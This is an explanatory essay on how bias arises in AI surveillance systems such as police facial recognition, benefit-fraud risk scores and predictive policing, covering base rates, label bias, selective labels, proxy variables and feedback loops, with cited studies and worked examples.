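# Bias in AI Surveillance: How It Arises, How It Compounds, and Why It Is a Distinct Harm

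## What do AI monitoring systems do, and what makes one biased?

AI monitoring systems are programs that search through people, places or messages and flag a few for someone's attention. Police forces are the best-known users, but welfare offices, border agencies, schools and shops run them too. Most use machine learning, in which developers give a program many past examples and the program adjusts its settings until its output fits them. Critics argue that such programs copy and spread the prejudices in those examples. Supporters answer that developers can test and correct a program more easily than an officer's hunch. The two sides disagree partly because they often use the word "bias" for different things.

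Place-based crime prediction software divides a city into small squares and uses the times and places of past burglaries to give a patrol sergeant a list of the squares where another burglary is most likely this week. Individual risk scores rank people instead of areas. A benefits office might score every new claim for its likelihood of fraud and send the highest-scoring claims to an investigator.

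Face recognition measures how alike two faces are. Police use it in three ways, and a British government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes only successful cases of each. Retrospective face recognition searches a stored image after an event. South Wales Police used it on CCTV images and arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. Live face recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and compares their faces with a watchlist, the set of faces the system looks for. The same force used it to find a missing 14-year-old girl. In officer-initiated face recognition, which the police call "operator-initiated", an officer photographs one person with a phone to check who they are. Officers in South Wales used it on a 15-year-old who they believed was missing and who would not give his name.

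Other models judge content or behaviour. A school could use a language model to flag threats in pupils' messages, and a railway could use a video model that raises an alert when someone climbs down onto the tracks. The City of Sydney has proposed adding AI to its public CCTV network, according to *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) in the newsletter Crow's Nest.

British figures give some idea of the scale of police facial recognition. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, according to a police inspectorate count cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Live scanning had reached 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales by March 2026, according to Parliament's research office, POST. In London, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 178 deployments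 between January and June, with a total of about 3.0 million faces (a person who passes the camera five times counts as five), 1,674 alerts and 825 arrests. In November, 100 of the force's officers were testing handheld scanning, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), which criticised the trial. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) mentions £11 million to triple the number of live-scanning vans, as well as plans for a specific law and a watchdog.

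### From data to response

These systems all follow the same five steps: data, label, score, threshold and human response. In the benefits office's system, the data are old claims, each with an income, a household size and a postcode. The label, which is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, is whether an investigator confirmed fraud. The office wants to know who commits fraud but has records only of who was caught, so the label is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one of interest.

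Once trained, the model scores each new claim. Managers choose a threshold, and the system raises an alert for any claim that scores above it. A person then reads the flagged claim and decides whether to open an investigation, stop the payments or do nothing.

Face recognition follows the same chain. Developers train the model on photographs labelled with each person's identity. In use, according to POST, the software finds the face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and scores the template's similarity to others on file. The threshold for an alert in some live police systems is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. London's police used 0.64 for every deployment in the first half of 2026. Raising the threshold reduces wrong alerts but causes the system to miss more faces, so whoever sets it chooses which error to make more likely.

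How people respond to a possible match depends on how the system is used. With a live camera, a nearby officer decides whether to approach the person. After a retrospective search, a trained operator compares the images by eye and passes any match to an investigator, who should look for other evidence before acting. People also decide earlier which records to keep, whose face goes on the watchlist and where to park the van, and a test of the model alone does not cover any of these choices.

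### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the benefits office scores 10,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The 40 fraudulent claims that the model flags are true positives, and the 199 honest ones are false positives. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50 fraudulent claims, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it wrongly flags, here 199 of 9,950 honest claims, or 2%. The base rate is how common the outcome is in a group, here 50 in 10,000 claims, or 0.5%.

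An investigator who opens all 239 flagged files will find fraud in 40 of them. Five alerts in six are false, even though the model clears 98% of honest claimants. There are 199 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small slice of the honest group outnumbers nearly the whole of the other. In general:

share of alerts that are true = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ [(base rate × true positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

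In this example, the share of alerts that are true is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.0199), or about 17%. If the same model reviews 10,000 claims of which 1,000 are fraudulent, it flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 180 honest ones, so about 82% of its alerts are true. The share is higher only because fraud is more common. The dispute over fair risk scores begins with the same arithmetic, applied to two groups of people with different base rates.

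Live face recognition is used to find people who are rarer still, yet most of its alerts in London are true because its false positive rate is far below the base rate. In the first half of 2026, the Metropolitan Police confirmed 10 of 1,674 alerts as false and listed about 30 others as true but unconfirmed. Roughly one face in 1,800 set off an alert that the force counted as true, and about one in 300,000 set off a confirmed false one.

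Laboratory figures would have suggested more false alerts than the street figures show. The National Physical Laboratory, a British centre for measurement science, tested the live system in 2023 for the police forces of London and South Wales. *Police use of facial recognition* summarises the results. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the system had an 89% chance of spotting someone on it and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert. At that worst rate, 3.0 million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, and London's watchlists are longer than the one in the test. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the vans unrecognised, so the street figures can't be used to calculate a true positive rate.

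An error rate also depends on whether one divides the wrong alerts by all the faces scanned or only by the number of alerts. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, counted nine wrong alerts and put the error rate at 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated that rate. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out that 3.08% of the trial's 292 alerts were wrong. The smaller figure is the chance that one scan of an ordinary passer-by produces a wrong alert. The larger is the chance that an alert is wrong, which is what an officer who has just received one needs to know.

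A system can also make few errors and still bring little benefit. Rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

In a retrospective search, the person in the image may not be in the database. British police search about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people detained at police stations. If the right person is among them, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests on the search tool. If the right person is missing, every face the software returns is wrong. The inspectorate found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, but this figure does not measure how many of those matches were correct.

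A risk score is calibrated if, in each group, it matches how often the outcome occurs among people given that score. If 200 claims from men and 100 from women score 30% for fraud, investigators should find about 60 frauds among the men's claims and 30 among the women's. Similarity scores in face recognition are not probabilities of this kind. A threshold of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a correct match, and in London about 99% of the alerts above it appear to have been correct.

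A well-calibrated risk score matches the fraud rate in its labels, which may differ from the real rate. If investigators have looked harder at one group, they will have recorded more fraud there, and scores that match those records can misstate the group's actual risk.

### Four meanings of "biased"

People call a monitoring system biased for at least four reasons. The data may misrepresent the world, as arrest records do if police search some streets for drugs and ignore others. The model may make more mistakes about one group, flagging its innocent members more often or missing its guilty members more often. The operators may use the system more on one group, however accurate the system is. Or the outcomes may be unequal, with more stops, arrests or cancelled payments per person in one group than in another.

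A camera van can have any one of these faults without the others. For example, a van might work on two shopping streets, East Street and West Street, whose crowds are the same size but come from different communities.

A watchlist might still include people whose warrants the courts have cancelled, in equal proportion from both communities. The data would be inaccurate, but neither community would fare worse than the other. If the watchlist were correct but the software wrongly matched East Street's shoppers three times as often, the model's error rates would be unequal. Nobody would be wrongly stopped, though, if officers compared the faces carefully and dismissed every false alert before approaching anyone.

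If that software were replaced with a version that is equally accurate for everyone, but the van went to East Street nine days in ten, shoppers there would go through nine times as many scans, even if nobody on the watchlist walked by and no alert sounded. If the van instead divided its days evenly, but more of the people with valid warrants happened to shop on East Street, police would make more arrests there even with accurate data and equal error rates. Some people would call that result biased, while others would say the system was working as it should.

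These four kinds of bias are rarely separate in real systems. Distorted records can lead police to aim a system at one district, and the extra scanning can then produce unequal arrests. Distinguishing them still matters because each requires different evidence. Questions about data include whether a model inherits prejudice from its records and whether predictions that steer patrols distort those records further. Tests of face recognition and language models mostly concern unequal error. Fairness in risk scores is harder to place because equal error rates, calibration and equal outcomes can conflict. The effects of surveillance on people who are never arrested largely concern aim, as does much of the argument that biased surveillance is a distinct wrong. The steps from camera to arrest matter for unequal outcomes. A fairness audit, which is a structured test for differences between groups,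 may resolve one of these questions without addressing the others.

Official assurances about bias tend to concern differences in error between groups. The Home Office describes its new algorithm for retrospective searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", and laboratory tests can support such a claim. Figures from street use are harder to interpret because a system that makes few mistakes leaves only a small sample of errors. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police had only ten false alerts in 2024–25, eight of which involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

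In *England* (2026), the civil-liberties group Statewatch expects objections based on inaccuracy to weaken as face recognition improves, but it opposes most uses of the technology anyway. One reason the case against face recognition can outlast better software is that police choose where to use it, and even a perfect matching algorithm would scan the same crowds. Of London's 178 deployments in the first half of 2026, 21 were on North End, a single street in Croydon, while Richmond station and Sloane Square had one each. The Metropolitan Police classed 175 of the 178 as visits to crime hotspots, which may be a good reason to return to North End so often. A list of locations also doesn't show the ethnicity of the people scanned.

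## How does bias pass from the data into the model?

Bias in police or benefits records often, but not always, passes into a model trained on them. The result depends on what the label records, whose outcomes were checked, which inputs the developers kept and what they chose to predict. Under some conditions, when officers single out one group, a model trained on their records can even treat that group more leniently.

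### Labels that record enforcement

Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 1,000 people in each group commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first group's streets heavily and catch 40% of its offenders, but they catch only 20% of the second group's. Their records then contain 400 offenders from the first group and 200 from the second. The recorded base rates are 4% and 2%, although the real rate is 10% in both.

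A model that fits these records perfectly will rate the heavily policed group as twice as risky. Developers would normally test the model on records held back from training. Police produced those records in the same way as the rest, so the predictions match them and the model appears accurate. It is also calibrated for both groups when measured only against the records. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the records would be the same whether a group offended twice as often or police caught its members twice as often.

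Researchers call this problem label bias, which is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. They can rarely measure it because they would need to know what people did as well as what police recorded. Speeding is an exception. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) combined police records with phone location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. At the same speed, police were 24 to 33% more likely to cite a minority driver than a white one, and minority drivers paid 23 to 34% more in fines. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

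A model trained on those citations would overstate how much minority drivers speed compared with white drivers. The study is limited because Lyft drivers are not a random sample of motorists and the researchers relied partly on software that predicts race from names, photographs and home locations. Even so, it comes much closer than most policing research to comparing a label with the behaviour it is supposed to record.

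### How closely arrests follow offending

The racial gap in arrest risk can reverse for some crimes. Researchers have plenty of evidence that minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop. Some developers and researchers therefore prefer to measure offending by arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this measure on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each listed as Black or White.

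| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

A model trained on these arrests could understate the risk of violence by Black offenders relative to White ones, the opposite of what critics of predictive policing usually expect.

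Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. Offenders were Black in 89% of the Memphis assaults and 57% of the Nashville ones. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate helped make the statewide rate 20 points lower for Black offenders than for White offenders.

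Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If police do put in less effort, the records that make Black offenders look less dangerous also reflect a failure to protect Black victims. The records also omit crimes that police never heard about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

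*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes an experimental crime prediction model in Chicago whose developers also studied arrests. They found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, police made more arrests there, while in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. Arrest data can therefore overstate a poor neighbourhood's share of one offence and understate its share of another, so developers can't assume they know the direction of the bias.

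### Outcomes known only for people who were checked

An officer has to search someone to learn whether they are carrying a weapon. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only for the people someone chose to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions create the same gap, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

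One might expect biased searches to produce a biased model. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that they can do the reverse. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 people in each carrying contraband. In each group, 200 people behave suspiciously in ways that officers notice but don't write down. Of those 200, 80 are carrying contraband, as are 20 of the other 800. Biased officers search everyone in one group but only the 200 suspicious people in the other. Developers could use the resulting records in three ways:

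| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Score for the over-searched group | Score for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Only those searched | 10% | 40% |
| Whether officers search someone | Everyone | 100% | 20% |
| Whether officers search someone and find contraband | Everyone | 10% | 8% |

The real rate is 10% in both groups. A model that predicts what searches find would direct officers away from the people they had been harassing, because so many of those searches were baseless and found nothing. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The model is still inaccurate, since its 40% for the other group is four times the real rate. If developers instead train the model to predict the officers' decisions, or treat everyone unsearched as innocent, the model inherits the bias. The same happens in the example with recorded rates of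 4% and 2%, because every offender whom police missed counts as innocent.

They also ran a simulation with New York's stop-and-frisk records, which include more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They hid selected searches to create versions of the data with different amounts of bias against Black pedestrians. As the bias grew, a model that predicted search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models that used either of the other labels put more there.

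Bias reversal requires that officers act on clues missing from the data and that search results be accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black suspects or overlook it on white ones, the label is biased and the proof no longer applies.

The same pointless stops can hide discrimination from researchers. If police stop Black people on weak grounds and white people only on strong ones, the recorded stops of Black people will include more harmless encounters. Officers may then appear to use force in a fairly similar share of stops of each group, even if they treat Black people worse in comparable situations. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, reanalysed New York police records to correct for this. A conventional analysis implied that 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, but their corrected estimate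 was 39%. The correction also raised the estimated number of people affected by racial bias in handcuffing between 2003 and 2013 from about 10,000 to about 56,000.

Those corrected figures depend partly on an assumption about how many stops were discriminatory, which the researchers took from earlier work. Their later *Corrigendum* concerns the values they used for this assumption in separate estimates for Black and Hispanic civilians. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the basic point that stop records leave out everyone whom officers saw but did not stop.

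Missing outcomes also distort tests of a finished model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against measuring disparity only among people whose outcomes are known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates for the whole population, but only under two assumptions. The first is that, among people who look alike in the data, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that everyone could have been either checked or passed over. An officer who searches on a well-founded hunch breaks the first assumption. The problem gets harder once a model chooses whom to check, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), because its scores then determine which outcomes are available for retraining.

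### Small groups and poor measurements

A model can also treat a group badly when every label is correct. Suppose a benefits office has records of 10,000 claimants with irregular incomes. Of these, 9,000 belong to a majority group with a 6% fraud rate, and 1,000 are seasonal farm workers with a 1% fraud rate. If the model has no input that distinguishes the two groups, its best overall prediction is a 5.5% chance of fraud for everyone. That is nearly right for the majority but more than five times the actual rate for the farm workers. The error hardly shows in the overall results because the farm workers are only a tenth of the sample. Here the office could fix the problem by adding an input for seasonal work.

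Some inputs mean different things for different people. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using days worked in the past three years to measure job stability. A woman who took maternity leave will look less stable than a man with the same attachment to his job.

### Why deleting race often fails

People often suggest removing race from the data. In the example with recorded rates of 4% and 2%, that would solve the problem if nothing else distinguished the two groups. With 600 recorded offenders among 20,000 people, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 3%.

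But suppose 90% of the heavily policed group live in one postcode and 90% of the lightly policed group live in another. The recorded rates for the two postcodes are 3.8% and 2.2%. A model that uses only postcodes will give the heavily policed group an average score of 3.64% and the other group 2.36%. Nearly two-thirds of the original gap remains, even though the model is never given anyone's race.

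Text can reveal far more about a person than a postcode does. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, converted 1,112 applications to a master's programme into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Given the embeddings of one man's and one woman's application, a simple model correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral wording, the model was still correct 81.2% of the time.

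They also measured how much bias such a model takes over. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers added points to the men's scores, took points from the women's, and trained models on the result. When label bias depends only on gender, the following formula applies:

bias in the model = bias with accurate labels + (average change to men's labels − average change to women's labels) × gender signal

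The gender signal is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male rises when someone rewrites the same application to sound male instead of female. It was 91.2% for these embeddings. If men's labels rise by one point and women's fall by one, the resulting gap is two points, and the model reproduces about 1.8 of them. With a shift of 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

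With the original scores, the model rated male versions of applications 0.67 points lower than female versions. Models with more complete applicant information showed almost no such bias, so the admissions officers probably did not cause it. More likely, the embeddings left out something relevant that correlated with gender, and the model used gender as a substitute for it. Bias in a model therefore does not prove that its labels were biased.

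Deleting an attribute sometimes works. In a simulation of bank lending, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that deletion reduced the effect of biased labels when the remaining input was free of bias. Police data rarely meet that condition, because home addresses and past arrests both correlate with race. Deletion can also make discrimination worse. A model may need race as an input to account for how many pointless searches one group has suffered, and Rambachan and Roth conclude that keeping it can sometimes reduce discrimination.

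### Choosing what to predict and what to include

Developers can introduce bias even when the data contain no errors. An algorithm in American health care was meant to find patients who needed extra help, but it predicted their future spending on care. The spending figures may have been accurate, but White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm underrated Black patients' needs.

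The choice of inputs also matters, because more information can make a model worse. Suppose two people have two arrests each, but police catch 40% of offences where one lives and 20% where the other lives. Two arrests suggest about five offences in the heavily policed area and about ten in the lightly policed one. The person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, yet may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would therefore help it predict arrests but make it worse at predicting crime.

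Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, turned this into a rule. Let Y be real offending, Y′ recorded arrest, X the inputs already in the model and Z the input that developers are thinking of adding. If the model is linear in Z, they should leave it out when

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Among people with the same values for the existing inputs, Z goes up with arrests but down with offending, or the reverse.

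Developers can calculate how an input such as neighbourhood relates to arrests, but they don't have the data to calculate how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had 25,918 felony cases from one US county, but they had to simulate the defendants' true offending, and the case for leaving out neighbourhood depended on how strongly they assumed it affects crime. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, extra information generally helps, as is usually advised.

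### The "dirty data" case studies

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) is the best-known investigation of biased records in police software. It identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the prediction systems. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

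The strongest case is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. Many of its inputs came from arrests, including drug arrests, and a person could be rated high-risk without a conviction. Civil-liberties lawyers and federal investigators had found that the city's police stopped people unlawfully and used unconstitutional force, and that both disproportionately affected Black residents. The published list covered 398,684 people, and 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score.

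More than a third of the people on Chicago's list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70% of that group had high-risk scores. Biased arrests can hardly explain a high score for someone with no arrests, so the list may have had other faults. The city ended the programme in 2019, according to Ziosi and Pruss.

In New Orleans, the data company Palantir provided a system that drew on police reports and on cards that officers filled in after street encounters. Federal investigators had already found unlawful stops and severe racial disparities in the city's arrests. According to city documents, the system identified mostly young Black men as the perpetrators and victims of violence, the same group that police had disproportionately targeted. Richardson and colleagues think biased data was partly responsible but accept that there could be other explanations.

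The link between biased police data and prediction systems is weakest in Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal court found that the sheriff's office had discriminated against Latino drivers, but there was no evidence that the office had a prediction system of its own. Four cities in the county had used or tested one and shared data or police resources with the sheriff, but the researchers found "no current evidence of dirty data in any of these systems".

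These case studies show that several departments had tainted records that their software could have used. The studies did not directly measure how those records changed a deployed model's output, which would require retraining the model without the suspect data or comparing its predictions with an independent measure of crime. This was hard to do in large part because police and vendors released little about what went into the systems.

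Vendors say they have dealt with bias in the data. PredPol, which made place-based software, used only the type, place and time of crimes and left out drug offences and traffic citations. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion when they decide what to record as a crime and how to classify it. Police in Los Angeles wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The department was already working with PredPol when the error came to light, although nobody has confirmed that the software used the faulty records.

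### When a model reduces, copies or enlarges bias

"Bias in, bias out" is often true, but not always. A model is likely to copy bias when the labels are skewed, the inputs reveal who belongs to which group, and developers use the scores without adjusting them. A model can reduce bias when officers' prejudice affects whom they check but not what they find, and developers train the model only on the results of those checks. Developers can also reduce bias by leaving out the inputs that would carry it into the model.

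A badly placed threshold is enough to enlarge bias. In the example with scores of 4% and 2%, a threshold of 3% would flag everyone in the heavily policed group and nobody in the other. Although the two groups offend equally, a twofold difference in their records would become a total difference in treatment.

Models can also enlarge bias before anyone sets a threshold. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods on the public data behind COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, to separate bias in the dataset from bias added by the model. They found that common models made the existing racial bias worse. This result depends on which differences between defendants one attributes to race, and researchers disagree about that, but it is some evidence that models can do more than reproduce the bias in their data.

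### Correcting biased labels

If developers knew the detection rates in the two-group example, they could correct the recorded rates by dividing 4% by 0.4 and 2% by 0.2, which gives 10% for both groups. They could make the same correction in training by counting each recorded offender from the heavily policed group 2.5 times and each one from the lightly policed group five times, and giving everyone else slightly less weight. Jiang and Nachum (2019) proved in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that such reweighting can be equivalent to training on the true labels, provided the bias takes a known form.

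But police records don't show detection rates. Recorded rates of 4% and 2% would also appear if police caught 40% of offenders in both groups and one group offended twice as often. In that case, reweighting would introduce a bias.

Recent methods try to use knowledge from outside the records. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses additional measurements that the source of bias does not affect. For assaults, hospital admissions might work if injured people from both groups were equally likely to seek treatment. With *ProbLog4Fairness*, developers state an assumption about how the labels are wrong and build it into training. They might assume, for example, that labels are correct for one group but sometimes wrong for another. Stating the assumption makes it easier to criticise, but it may still be false.

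Isley and colleagues changed the inputs but not the labels. With help from admissions staff, they drew up 396 specific measures, such as course grades and the strength of recommendation letters, and had a language model score each application on them. Models trained on these measures showed almost no gender bias, even when the labels were heavily biased. These models predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embedding models did but predicted the original scores more accurately, so a developer who tested only against the biased scores would have picked the wrong model.

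Their method would be harder to use in policing. Admissions staff can say what makes a good application, and most of that evidence is in the file. But many of the obvious inputs for a crime model, such as past arrests, come from the same enforcement that biased the labels. Even in admissions, biased labels could lead a model to undervalue something women do more often, such as public service.

Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that when labels are biased, requiring equal true positive rates can lead to the best possible model under certain conditions, but also requiring equal false positive rates can rule that model out. In the two-group example, a perfect system would flag all 1,000 offenders in each group and nobody else. Judged against the police records, it would find every recorded offender in both groups, but the offenders missing from the records would look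 like innocent people wrongly flagged. There would be 600 of them in the heavily policed group and 800 in the lightly policed one, giving apparent false positive rates of 6.3% and 8.2%. A rule requiring equal false positive rates would therefore reject the system even though it had made no errors.

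## What happens when predictions decide where police look next?

When police patrol where a model sends them, they record crime there, and those records help determine the next prediction. Researchers call this a feedback loop. In theory, it can send every patrol to one of two areas that have almost the same amount of crime. In practice, its strength depends largely on whether the records come from officers or residents. Officers can discover incidents only where they are, while residents report them from all over the city. Software that learns from incidents officers discover, such as drug possession, is prone to runaway feedback. The evidence for runaway feedback is much weaker for burglary and car theft, which police mostly hear about from victims.

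### Crime as aftershocks

Much of the research concerns PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles adapted from a method of predicting earthquake aftershocks. It came out in 2011 and was among the most widely used programs of its kind, according to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that analysed its predictions. It is based on the idea that one crime makes another more likely nearby for a while, because burglars return to streets they know and gangs retaliate.

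PredPol uses squares 500 feet across and estimates the crime rate in each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square at time t, μ is the square's background rate, and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime there. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

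Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1, and a square has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, or one every 20 days. A burglary immediately raises the rate to 0.07. A week later the rate is about 0.06, and after a month it is almost back to 0.05. Officers receive a map of the squares with the highest rates and patrol those squares when they have time.

The formula treats a burglary that a resident reports the same as an offence that an officer comes across. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol therefore predicts recorded incidents, not crime itself.

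### One officer and two areas

To study the loop mathematically, Ensign and colleagues modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, North and South. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a black ball for each one in South. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. An area with 60% of the recorded crime therefore gets a patrol on about 60% of days.

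The model's assumptions favor the police. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime at exactly the true rate of whichever area they visit.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in North, the chance of going back there rises from a half to two-thirds. Finding a second crime there raises it to three-quarters. Each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills, so North's share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random level. That level follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve for proportions, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

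If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, North's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. If the extra red balls came from years of heavier policing in North, the officer could patrol forever without correcting the error, even though both areas have the same amount of crime. An officer who chose the area by tossing a coin every morning would learn that the crime rates were equal.

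Now suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in North and an 11% chance in South. If patrols start out evenly divided, the officer finds about 50 crimes in North and 55 in South over 1,000 days. South gets 52% of the new balls, so its share of patrols rises slightly above half. With more patrols and slightly more crime, South then gets an even larger share of the new balls. This continues until South, which has 52% of the crime, gets all the patrols.

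The drift toward South can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps every record, South will typically have only about 55% of patrols after 40 years. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software gives less weight to old records, as PredPol does.

### Adding the crimes that residents report

Real crime records also include incidents that residents report whether or not an officer is nearby. An extended version of the urn gives discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, which add up to 1. Suppose the daily crime rate is 20% in North and 30% in South, and residents report crime in proportion to those rates. North then has 40% of the crime and ought to get 40% of the patrols.

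Patrols settle down when North's share of them equals its share of new records. Solving for that point gives:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

κ = w_r(r_N + r_S) ÷ [w_d(d_S − d_N)]

In these formulas, x is North's long-run share of patrols and s is its share of crime, here 0.4. The rates of reported crime are r_N and r_S, and the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime are d_N and d_S. κ is large when most recorded crimes come from reports and small when most come from discoveries.

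With equal weights, κ is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1), or 5. North's share is then 3 − √(9 − 2), or about 35%. If discovered incidents carry 90% of the weight, κ falls to 0.56 and North's share to about 16%.

| Weight of discovered incidents | North's share of crime | North's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 35.4% |
| 90% | 40% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |

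Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents weaken the loop but can't remove it, though at a weight of 10% the remaining error is only half a percentage point. Many kinds of crime probably belong near that end of the table. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research that found victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. Drug possession belongs near the other end because it rarely has a victim who would call the police.

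### Discounting crime from heavily patrolled areas

The proposed correction gives less weight to crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. Suppose the officer has spent 90 of the past 100 days in North and 10 in South. If they discover a crime on 20% of days in North and 30% of days in South, they will have found about 18 crimes in North and three in South, so North appears to have 86% of the crime.

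Under the correction, the department keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. It keeps 10% of North's incidents and 90% of South's, which leaves averages of 1.8 in North and 2.7 in South. North's share is now 40%, as it should be. Reported incidents don't need this correction, because residents can make reports wherever the officer is.

A department can make this change without access to the software's internal workings, since it only filters the input data. Throwing away most of the discovered incidents wastes data, so a department could instead keep them all and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often police visit the area. Survey researchers use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

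The correction accounts for where officers go but not for what they do there. If they search more people per hour in North, they will find more crime on each patrol, and the correction will not remove that excess from the data. The correction also assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The simulation that started much of this debate used drug crime, where the loop should be strongest. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived. They made the estimates by applying a national health survey to an artificial population with the city's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

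Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This part of the study had no feedback loop, and the disparity came directly from the arrest records.

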